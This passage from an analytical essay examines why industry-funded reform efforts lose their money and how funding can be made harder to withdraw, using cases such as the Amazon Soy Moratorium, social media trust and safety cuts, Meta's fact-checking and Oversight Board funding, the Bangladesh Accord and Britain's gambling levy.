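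GARM was unusually easy to close. It was a small project inside a trade federation with many other purposes, and its members could go on choosing where to advertise without it. To defend it, the federation would have had to pay for years of litigation. Eventual victory in court did little to help GARM because the lawsuit had done its damage in the first week.

### Soy traders: a penalty that applied to everyone at once

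The Amazon Soy Moratorium lasted much longer. In 2006, after pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The cut-off date was later set at July 2008. The pact was stricter than Brazilian law, which allows a farmer in the Amazon to clear up to 20% of a property. Farmers who had legally cleared land complained that they could not sell their soy to the largest buyers.

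Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, responded with a law that took tax incentives away from companies in the pact, and other states passed similar laws. Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, puts the sum involved at 4.7 billion reais. The Mato Grosso law took effect at the start of 2026, and the major traders withdrew that January.

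The penalty alone can explain the pact's breakup, without a cascade. Every large trader faced the same heavy penalty from the same date, and it was enough to make leaving worthwhile whatever the others did. In Granovetter's terms, the law cut every large trader's threshold to zero. The timing is also much clearer evidence of cause than any in the banking case, because the pact had survived for almost two decades and broke up in the month the penalty began.

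Brazil's Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026 that the moratorium was constitutional, but that the states could still deny tax incentives to companies that took part (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The court also ended all the legal cases over the moratorium, including an antitrust case based on the argument that competing buyers had formed a cartel (O Tempo, 2026, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*). The traders' association welcomed the ruling and spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

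The loss is likely to be substantial. Sá Pessoa cites a study published in *Science* in July 2026, which found that the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity. The study estimates that ending it could lead to up to 1.4 million more hectares of deforestation over the next ten years.

### Whether the banks just wanted to lend to oil companies

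There is much less evidence that the banking alliance changed what its members did. This matters when weighing a simpler explanation for the exits, which is that lending to oil, gas and coal companies was profitable, the banks wanted to do more of it, and they used antitrust as a respectable excuse.

*Banking on Climate Chaos*, an annual count by a group of environmental organisations, found that the world's 65 largest banks provided $869 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024, about $162 billion more than the year before. The American banks were members of the alliance for almost all of that year. Membership did not stop the increase, so it is hard to see why a bank would need to leave in order to lend.

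A more careful study supports the same conclusion. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks reduced lending to the polluting industries they had targeted, but the other banks reduced lending to those industries by about as much. Companies that borrowed from committed banks were also no more likely to set climate targets of their own.

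If a pledge doesn't restrict lending, the profits from lending are not a reason to abandon it. This objection is stronger because HSBC and Barclays left after the alliance made its targets easier to meet in April 2025. But the European results may not hold for American banks, and past lending may understate what the pledge would eventually have cost. Many members had set targets for 2030, and a bank that expected to miss them could have left while the political climate gave it a good excuse.

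The pursuit of profit can also create the legal risk that leads a company to leave. A bank that promises net zero while increasing its loans to oil companies invites accusations of misleading its customers and investors. Leaving the alliance removes part of that risk, which the bank faces only because it wants to keep lending to those companies.

The obvious test is to compare how much banks lent to fossil fuel companies after leaving with how much similar banks that stayed lent. The first banks left only at the end of 2024, and a bank often agrees a loan years before the borrower draws the money, so lending in 2025 partly reflects decisions made while the departing banks were still members. Total lending would also rise or fall with oil prices and American energy policy even if no bank had left.

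Many of the banks that left the alliance said they would keep their own climate targets, which would fit the idea that they were escaping a penalty on membership. But by October 2026 leading banks were scaling back their net-zero commitments and in some cases dropping them, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026). If antitrust had been the only problem, these banks could have kept their individual targets, since a promise that a bank makes alone is not an agreement with its competitors. The legal threat explains why they left the alliance when they did, but it is a poor explanation for why some of them then weakened or dropped their own targets.

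## Social media safety work as a cost that executives can cut

A social media company can do less about abuse and fraud simply by employing fewer people to deal with them, whereas a bank that leaves a climate alliance has to resign, which reporters notice. The industry calls this work trust and safety. It includes writing the rules on what users may post, finding posts that break them and handling complaints. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 people in the profession worldwide. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that 40,000 people work on its safety and security.

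### Why safety teams are easy to cut

Trust and safety work earns no revenue directly. It can protect revenue, because advertisers don't want their brands next to abuse, and it can keep a company out of trouble with regulators. These benefits are hard to measure because a company can't count the scandals it avoided.

Suppose a safety team costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion scandal from 6% to 1% (the figures are invented). The team prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, twice what it costs. If an executive closes it, the company saves $50 million a year for certain, and the chance of avoiding a scandal is 94% over one year and 83% over three. An executive who leaves after three years will therefore probably appear to have saved the company $150 million.

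Blackwell held workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation at companies and outside groups. She concludes that business incentives conflict with user safety and lead to chronic underinvestment. The arithmetic above suggests why workers in this field may be right to want more spending on safety, although people in most professions think their employers should spend more on their work. She also quotes a description of safety teams as "most often born in a crisis", which would make them vulnerable to cuts once executives have forgotten the crisis.

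One executive can usually close a safety team alone, because there are no other members to consult, as there would be in an alliance, and often no long contract to break. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even the board can do little to stop him.

### Twitter under a new owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, for $44 billion in late October 2022. By mid-December he had laid off about 3,700 people, half the workforce, to cut costs, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council*. More than 1,000 others had resigned, including Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety. Fortune (2023) reported that the company cut at least a dozen more safety staff in Dublin and Singapore in January. Roth's successor, Ella Irwin, confirmed that there had been job cuts but disputed which areas were affected.

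The most exact figures come from Australia, where the online safety regulator has the legal power to demand answers. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* includes the company's replies, which list the reductions made after the purchase.

| Staff worldwide | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 80% |
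| Moderators employed directly | 52% |
| Public policy staff | 78% |

Twitter's trust and safety staff as a whole shrank less than the company did, so Musk doesn't seem to have singled them out when he cut jobs. The trust and safety total probably includes outside contractors, who do much of the routine reviewing, and that would explain why it fell so much less than the numbers of engineers and directly employed moderators.

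The company also took longer to respond to user reports. Its median response time rose by 20% for tweets and by 75% for direct messages, where it relied entirely on users to report hateful conduct. Staff cuts are an obvious explanation, but the company had also reinstated 6,103 banned users, apparently in Australia alone, so there may have been more abuse to report. Blackwell cites research that found the average proportion of hate speech on Twitter quadrupled within weeks of the purchase. That seems too fast for staff cuts to be the only cause. Some users were probably testing what the new owner would allow.

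Neither letting banned users back nor Musk's next decision, to dissolve Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, saved any wages. The council consisted of about 100 civil rights groups, child protection charities and other organisations, which had advised Twitter since 2016 as volunteers and had no power over individual posts. Shortly before a meeting with Twitter's staff planned for 12 December 2022, the company e-mailed members to say that the council was "not the best structure" for getting outside advice. O'Brien and Ortutay (2022) report in *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* that three members had resigned four days earlier, saying that users were becoming less safe. Musk had then amplified accusations that the council had neglected child exploitation. In their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), former members complained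 that Twitter's leaders had spread disinformation about what the council did.

Musk's views about speech, which differed from those of Twitter's previous leaders, explain the layoffs and the closing of a volunteer council better than the need to save money does. Musk had bought Twitter partly with borrowed money, so the need to save can explain most of the layoffs, but it can't explain closing a council whose members were unpaid.

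### The layoffs of 2023

Safety teams also shrank at companies that had not changed hands. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023) quotes a May 2023 CNBC story reporting that Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Twitter had all drastically reduced their safety teams while cutting costs. Technology companies had been laying people off in every department. PYMNTS reported nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 in the first months of 2023.

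Meta planned to cut 21,000 jobs in its layoffs of late 2022 and 2023. According to AdExchanger's *Who Needs Trust And Safety?* (2023), those who left included 200 content moderators, more than 100 people working on platform integrity and 16 from Instagram's well-being group. Meta also disbanded a team building a tool to let fact-checkers add comments to misleading articles.

The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* calls the effect on Meta's safety work "outsized", but the job numbers don't show this. The groups above add up to roughly 320 people, about 1.5% of the 21,000. Reporters may have missed many others, but without a full list there is no good evidence that Meta cut safety harder than the rest of the company. ABC 17 News' *'It's an especially bad time'* reports that Zuckerberg said Meta had hired many experts in areas outside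 engineering and suggested that such roles might be cut. That would hurt safety teams, which employ many policy specialists, even if nobody intended to weaken them.

Google's cuts were more clearly uneven. Its Jigsaw unit, which builds moderation tools and studies threats such as censorship, lost at least a third of its staff, while Google's parent company cut about 6% of jobs overall. But Jigsaw was a small research unit, and most of Google's moderation happens elsewhere, for example at YouTube. Some accounts are therefore misleading when they describe the Jigsaw cuts as a loss of a third of Google's staff fighting misinformation.

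### CrowdTangle and the loss of access

Meta next withdrew a source of data, CrowdTangle, which let journalists and researchers see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting the most attention. Facebook bought the tool in 2016. Journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular posts. Right-wing commentators often dominated these lists, and some executives thought this made the company look bad. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users for the tool in 2022 and closed it on 14 August 2024.

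Meta said it replaced CrowdTangle because the tool gave an incomplete picture. This was true, because CrowdTangle counted reactions, comments and shares but not views, and a post can provoke many angry comments without reaching many people. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts. However, researchers have to apply for access, and Meta limited the library to academic and non-profit work, so most commercial newsrooms lost their access.

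No new donor could replace that access. The closure probably happened because Meta wanted more control over who saw the data. Cost is a poor explanation, since Meta was also paying to build the new library.

### Why Meta ended American fact-checking

Zuckerberg announced on 7 January 2025 that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) reports that the partnership had lasted eight years. Meta paid independent news organisations to check suspicious posts. These organisations chose which claims to investigate, did their own reporting and rated the accuracy of each. According to PolitiFact, one of the partners, Meta then showed misleading posts to fewer people and notified users who had shared them.

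Meta replaced the American programme with Community Notes, which it modelled on a system at X. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed trust. Meta also argued that too much legitimate political speech had been given warning labels, and says in *Community Notes* that it should not be the arbiter of truth. These criticisms have some merit, because fact-checkers can favour one side through the claims they choose to examine, even if every verdict is correct. Many Republicans distrusted them, and labels from people whom half the audience distrusts may do little good.

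In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*, Sanders (2025) replied that she didn't recognise the censorious programme Meta described. Her strongest point is that Meta decided what happened to a post after a fact-checker had rated it. If too many posts were losing their audience, Meta could have softened the penalty and kept the fact-checkers. Meta published no data to support the charge of bias. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) cites research in four countries that found fact-checks reduce belief in false claims for weeks, but this doesn't settle whether Meta's partners were fair in choosing which claims to check.

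Political pressure is the main rival explanation. The announcement came less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reports that Meta's executives had moved quickly after the election to repair relations with conservatives. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the campaign, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably." But Zuckerberg had told Congress in August 2024, when the election could have gone either way, that he regretted giving in to the Biden administration's pressure over posts about COVID-19. He may well have wanted to loosen Meta's rules for some time and done so when it was also politically useful.

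Cost is a much less plausible explanation. By 2022, Meta said it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, or very roughly $17 million a year. In 2024, it took in $17 million in revenue about every hour. Automation doesn't explain the decision either, because Meta cut back its automated detection of rule-breaking posts in the same announcement. Automation better explains job losses at TikTok, which put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025 as it gave more of the work to AI.

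The early results of Community Notes depend on the measure used. Meta says that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks once did. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them. The figure for X was 20.5%. Both claims can be true if volunteers and professionals check different things. Mantzarlis used to run the International Fact-Checking Network, and AFP is one of Meta's partners abroad, so neither is a neutral judge. But the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines, which any such system should catch.

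In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It plans on "transitioning" its fact-checking programme there if the tests succeed, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had warned that notes should not replace fact-checkers. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Language may be the whole reason, since Brazilians speak Portuguese, but Brazil's Supreme Court had also made platforms more liable for users' posts in 2025.

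### What European law protected

Meta kept fact-checking in the European Union, where journalists' groups had urged the European Commission to intervene, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The obvious explanation is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, for example to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also give qualified researchers access to public data and publish the number of moderators working in each EU language. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations.

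None of this obliges a company to pay fact-checkers or keep a certain number of staff, but cutting them could count against a company that has to show it is reducing risks. Based on its 2024 revenue, Meta's maximum fine would have been almost $10 billion. If keeping fact-checkers cut the chance of that fine by even 0.2 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than the roughly $17 million a year the whole programme seems to have cost.

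A separate EU code on disinformation includes commitments to work with fact-checkers, but companies can choose whether to sign it and which commitments to accept. Twitter left the code in May 2023. Google told the European Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

Platforms have a poor record on the work the law specifically covers. X's reports showed that its moderation team shrank by almost 20% between late 2023 and spring 2024, and that its coverage of EU languages fell from 11 to 7. The European Commission demanded an explanation. It also opened a case against Meta in April 2024, partly because Meta was about to close CrowdTangle with European elections due in June. Meta responded with a public CrowdTangle dashboard for each member state during the elections, then closed the tool in August as planned.

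In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failing. Fact-checking therefore survived in Europe even though the law doesn't require it, while researchers' access to data, which the law does require, fell short. This may be because ending fact-checking would have been a very public provocation, whereas a slow application process for data attracts little attention outside universities.

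### How much fact-checkers depended on Meta

The International Fact-Checking Network surveys the organisations that signed its code of principles each year. These figures come from its 2024 report and its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Each survey had 141 respondents, more than three quarters of the signatories.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
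| Average share of revenue from TikTok | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Groups in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Groups that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Groups that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

In 2025, 56.9% of the groups got at least half of their income from a single source, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. Before the effects of Meta's decision were clear, 29.3% expected to cut staff because of it. A larger share eventually cut staff, partly because the American government also closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, that year.

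The revenue shares are averages of the groups' own estimates. A tiny outlet counts as much as a large one, so the averages don't show what share of all fact-checking money came from Meta. They also add up to more than 100% (about 172% in 2024 and 128% in 2025), apparently because the network left some groups out of the average for a source that gave them nothing. Only 12.9% of groups worked for TikTok in 2024, so if its 11.9% share were an average across all groups, TikTok would have supplied more than 90% of its partners' income. That is hardly possible, because most of them also worked for Meta.

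Meta's apparent decline from 45.5% to 34.3% may therefore come partly from a change in counting. Both surveys also asked Meta's partners to choose a range for the share of their income that came from Meta. The midpoints of those ranges average about half in both years. Fewer groups were partners in 2025, but those that remained seem to have depended on Meta about as much as before.

### Filling the gap

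Revenue dependence matters because it determines how hard a lost funder is to replace. Suppose a group has a total income of 100 and one funder provides a share s of it. If that funder leaves, the other income is 100 × (1 − s), and it has to grow by

s / (1 − s)

to bring the total back to 100. With s at 45.5%, other income of 54.5 must grow by 45.5, which is an increase of 83%.

| Share of income lost | Growth needed in other income |
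|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 34.3% | 52% |
| 45.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% |

A group that loses Meta's funding must increase its other income to replace it, and the increase needed rises much faster than Meta's share of the group's income. An average share therefore makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose one group gets 10% of its income from Meta and another gets 90%. The first must raise its other income by 11%, and the second must raise it to ten times its current level. Their average share is 50%, which suggests that each must only double its other income. In the 2025 survey, 21.2% of Meta's partners got more than three quarters of their income from Meta.

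However, the formula assumes the group wants to keep doing everything it did before. If some of its costs came from work done only for Meta, it can drop that work. A group that loses 45.5 of its 100 in income but cuts 20 in costs has to raise only 25.5 more from its other sources, an increase of 47%.

Full Fact, a British charity, got more than a third of its income from large technology companies. Full Fact (2025) announced in October 2025 that Google had stopped its funding, which had come to over £1 million the previous year, given directly or through funds Google supports. The charity blamed the companies' wish to please the American government, though it had no statement from Google saying so. It then appealed to the public and signed up just over 2,000 monthly donors, who would each have to give about £42 a month to replace £1 million a year.

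Such groups rarely survive on donations alone. At a fact-checkers' conference in 2026, the media executive Peter Erdelyi said that only two or three of the 20 organisations he had studied did so (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). He suggested selling services, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose main income had come from Meta, worked with the police on scams to stay open (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). Such work can create conflicts of interest, since a fact-checker that works with the police may later need to check what the police say.

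### Why most fact-checkers survived

Far fewer fact-checking projects have closed than these numbers might suggest. The Duke Reporters' Lab has counted such projects since 2014, and its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active on 1 June 2026, down about 4% in a year but more than twice the roughly 180 at the end of 2016. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and only 10 began, the first time closures had outnumbered openings by three to one.

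So many fact-checking projects survived mainly because most had not lost Meta's money. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reports that nearly 160 projects took part in Meta's programme in early 2025, only about a third of the total. Meta formally ended the programme only in the United States, and Jacobson reports that many of the programmes it supports elsewhere were still running in June 2026. The census is therefore weak evidence that fact-checkers can do without Meta, and Latin America may soon provide a harder test.

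The number of American fact-checking projects fell from 65 to 61 during 2025, but most had never been Meta's partners. Among those that had, The Daily Caller stopped updating its fact-checking site in April 2025. The Dispatch, a conservative publication, had vowed to continue fact-checking and said that it had never done it for Meta's money. Between October 2025 and June 2026, it added just one article to its fact-checking section, though its editor said that other articles had included fact-checks and that he hoped to restart the section. Lead Stories had already found another funder and was doing much of its work for TikTok's parent company, according to Fox News.

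The number of projects also doesn't show how much each one shrank. A newsroom that dismisses half of its fact-checkers still counts as one project. Output across the field fell modestly. In the first five months of 2025, fact-checkers published about 38,000 articles with a tag that search engines recognise, down from about 40,500 a year earlier. About a third of the groups in the network's survey belong to commercial media companies, which can choose to keep funding a small fact-checking desk through a bad year.

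Logically Facts, the Irish subsidiary of the British company Logically, checked posts for Meta and for TikTok in Europe. Logically was founded in 2017 and combined human fact-checkers with AI. It had raised almost £30 million from investors and won large government contracts, but BeBeez reports that it had cut about 40 of its 200 jobs to save money. Meta and TikTok then stopped working with Logically, for what UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) calls "commercial reasons".

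In July 2025, Logically went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and immediately sold its technology and brand to a company run by one of its former directors. The sale saved more than 50 jobs, but Logically Facts stopped publishing that year. The buyer could still sell the technology to other customers, but the fact-checking had depended on two platforms. Having two patrons gave Logically Facts little protection because both were in the same industry and lost interest at about the same time.

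## Funding that a company cannot easily withdraw

Logically Facts lost both its main customers because neither had any obligation to stay. A reform group can try to avoid this by settling the terms while the company still wants its help. It can ask for the money in advance, or for a contract that someone else can enforce. A government can make payment compulsory. The group can also look for funders who lose money when accidents happen, since they have their own reasons to keep paying.

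| Design | Who can stop the money | How quickly | What the companies still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in advance | Nobody, once the company has paid; the company, for anything more | At the next payment | Cooperation, access and sometimes appointments |
| Enforceable contract | Each company, when its term ends | Often after several years | Whether to sign again |
| Compulsory payment | The government, or a condition written into a settlement | As long as it takes to change the law, or as soon as the condition fails | Lobbying over the terms |
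| Payers who lose from accidents | The payers | At any time, at some cost to themselves | The budget, and sometimes what the public sees |

### Money paid in advance: Meta's Oversight Board

In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook (now Meta) announced a trust to protect the Oversight Board's independence, with an initial $130 million from the company. Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also answer the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them.

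The trust that funds the Oversight Board is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has already paid in. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta would not get a refund if the Board closed either. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression.

The same agreement does not require Meta to pay anything more, except for certain insurance premiums. The trustees can recommend further funding, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". They also need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, form a new company or move money to another trust.

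Meta also appoints the trustees and can tell them to resign without giving a reason, but only at certain times. For a reappointed trustee, who serves three years, those times are the first twelve months and the last six, or half the term. The first period appears to have been six months until an amendment in December 2025, so Meta could previously remove a reappointed trustee during only a third of the term. Meta has no such power over the Board's own members, whose contracts the trustees control.

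Meta added $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board. Accounts of the next round differ. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta committed in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) describes a single contribution of $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027.

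In 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had significantly reduced the Board's funding that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Meta can't reduce money already in the trust, so if the report is right, part of the money the Board was counting on must have been promised but not yet paid in.

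In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund the Board through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* gives no amount, but MediaPost cites a Reuters figure of $13 million. The Board says Meta had previously contributed $310 million to cover roughly the eight years from 2020 to 2027, or nearly $39 million a year. If the $13 million has to pay for all of 2028, the Board will have about a third of its previous annual average. It may also have savings, and it had already cut its budget in 2024.

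*Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats an earlier report that Meta had transferred only half of a reduced payment for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future. Withholding the rest would have given Meta some leverage in those talks.

### What a trust cannot buy

The Board also needs Meta's cooperation. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been sending it fewer cases and policy questions. The Board would still have work, because users appeal to it directly. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024, only eight of them referred by Meta. But Meta's referrals matter despite their small number, because they include questions about policies that affect every user.

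Meta's account is more encouraging. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the Board took on a request for advice about expanding Community Notes abroad and its first review of how Meta disables accounts in the second half of 2025. Both descriptions could be true if the slowdown came later. Carozza says Meta has since renewed its promise to refer difficult cases to the Board. However, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, Meta did not consult the Board before it loosened its moderation rules and ended fact-checking in the United States.

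When a patron is losing interest, the obvious response is to find another. The Board has talked to AI companies, and the trust's stated purpose already covers online platforms other than Meta's. But the Board cannot formally work for another company without changing its legal documents, which requires Meta's approval. Engadget reports that talks began in the autumn of 2025 and that Meta had not agreed by the following spring. Meta has reason to hesitate, because Board members have seen confidential details of its systems and the new clients would be its competitors. In Emerson's terms, though, Meta's power over the Board comes partly from its ability to block other funders.

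The trust seems to have protected the Board's freedom to criticise Meta. In April 2025 the Board publicly criticised Meta's decisions to end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on immigration and gender identity. In October 2026 it issued another public statement on Meta's conduct, about the company's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). Members can make such statements without risking this year's salaries, though Meta may become less willing to make its next payment to the trust.

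The Board has also had some effect on Meta, which started labelling AI-generated content after the Board recommended it. The Board says that Meta has carried out, is carrying out, or says it already does 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations, though including the last group inflates the figure.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a legal critique, describes the Board as existing "at the whim of its creator". This overstates Meta's control over money already in the Board's trust, but it is about right for future money and for cooperation. Philip Morris's final payment to its foundation likewise guaranteed neither further money nor cooperation. Similarly, an endowment for the outside evaluators that AI companies now let examine their models could pay the evaluators' staff but could not get them access to the models.

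Prepayment has a drawback for the public too, because a body with several years' funding can carry on even if it achieves little. Critics have long complained that the Board is too slow, and it decided only about 200 cases in its first five years.

### Contracts that unions can enforce

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing companies responded with two five-year safety programmes. About 200 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. The Accord covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the federations' law firm. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

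Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* lists what the Accord required. Independent inspectors examined every supplier and published their reports. Factories had to make the repairs, brands had to ensure the repairs were funded, and a supplier that refused could lose its customers. Brands also promised to keep up their orders from Bangladesh for two years. Without that promise, a brand could have avoided the expense by moving its orders to another country.

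The federations could take a brand to arbitration if it broke these terms. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2018) does not name. One brand agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million towards repairs at 150 factories, according to DW's *Unions hail deal to pay out for garment worker safety* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases that July. IndustriALL (2018), one of the federations, said the brands had met all the terms of their settlements.

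The payment was only about $15,000 a factory, and it arrived more than four years after the collapse. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never decided how much a brand has to contribute. Even so, the cases are good evidence that the contract was binding, because a brand that could have left without penalty would have had little reason to pay $2.3 million.

The Alliance required much less of its members. *Thinking beyond Accord and Alliance*, an opinion piece in The Daily Star, says that the Alliance left brands in complete control of inspections and that its loans for repairs were voluntary. The piece also claims that Gap and Walmart chose the Alliance because it protected them from lawsuits.

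*When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compares the two programmes. It uses "industrial democracy" for arrangements that the people affected help to govern, and contrasts these with corporate programmes that treat workers as passive recipients. The distinction matters in practice because a contract depends on someone being willing to enforce it. Brands have little reason to sue each other over factory repairs, whereas unions do have a reason to enforce the contract, although few Bangladeshi garment workers belong to one.

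Both programmes reported in 2018 that factories had finished most of the repairs, so the Accord, which was binding, did not clearly get more done in its first five years. The clearer difference is that the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord continued under new agreements and later expanded to Pakistan.

Renewal was still the weak point, because a brand could leave at the end of the five years without breaking any promise. The federations and some of the brands agreed a new version well before the first expired, but each brand had to decide again whether to join. Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues counted just over 50 brands in it early on, about a quarter of the original number, in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings*. Many more joined later.

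The contract also did not bind Bangladesh. Factory owners resented inspectors who answered to foreign brands and unions, and a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's local office to close. In 2020 a new council took over the Accord's work in the country. The inspections continued, but factory owners sit on the council alongside the brands and unions, which gives them a say in how the inspections are run.

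### Compulsory payment: Britain's gambling levy

A statutory levy is a payment that the law requires companies to make for a stated purpose. The funding does not depend on companies choosing to renew it, because a company can avoid paying only by leaving the business or persuading the government to change the law.

Britain first spent years trying a voluntary system. Gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment as a condition of their licences, but the regulator set no amount, and some paid as little as £1 a year. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment services and public information. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but no government used it for two decades.

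The unused power seems to have had some effect. In 2019, with politicians openly discussing a levy, five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions to 1% of revenue by 2023, ten times the usual rate. Maxwell and colleagues would expect this from companies when regulation is a serious threat but not yet certain. The promise didn't prevent the levy, perhaps because it did not bind the companies that were paying £1.

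Britain's gambling levy began in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, with online companies paying the highest rate. An online company that keeps £500 million a year owes £5.5 million, even if it opposes the research. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment (mainly through the National Health Service), 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

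None of this money was set aside for GambleAware, which had campaigned for a levy. In July 2025 the charity announced that it would close by the end of March 2026. Public bodies now decide how to spend the money, and the charities GambleAware used to fund must apply to them.

Some campaigners welcomed this because they thought GambleAware's reliance on the industry had led it to focus on the behaviour of individual gamblers instead of the design of the products. The health service in England had already decided in 2022 to stop taking the industry's voluntary money for its gambling clinics. But the end of voluntary funding affected GambleAware's staff and partners much as a patron's withdrawal would have, because the levy secured funding for the work but not for GambleAware itself.

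The work now depends on ministers, who can change the levy rates with Parliament's approval or give the money to different bodies. It also depends on gambling revenue, because the levy is a share of it. Funding for treatment therefore rises when people lose more money and falls if prevention reduces those losses.

### A settlement with a hidden exit

The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, seemed to have equally secure funding. The money came from a November 1998 settlement between 46 American states and the four largest cigarette companies, which the states had sued over the cost of treating smokers. The companies had to pay the foundation $25 million a year for ten years. They also had to pay for a national public education campaign, with $250 million in the first year and $300 million in each of the next four.

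The foundation spent much of this on "truth", an advertising campaign that told teenagers how cigarette companies had misled people. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly et al., 2005) found that smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and attributed about 22% of the fall, or around 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The estimate compares places where teenagers saw more of the advertisements with places where they saw fewer, so other local differences could account for some of it.

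After 2003 the companies had to keep paying $300 million a year only if the manufacturers in the settlement had at least 99.05% of the American cigarette market. They had almost all of it in 1998. But the settlement raised their costs, small manufacturers outside it could sell cheaper cigarettes, and the condition failed once those outsiders had 1% of the market.

The large payments stopped in 2003. The foundation's income from the companies fell from $325 million to $25 million a year, and the remaining payments ran out a few years later. No company had to announce or defend a withdrawal. But the states had negotiated indefinite payments for themselves, although these also shrink when companies outside the agreement gain market share.

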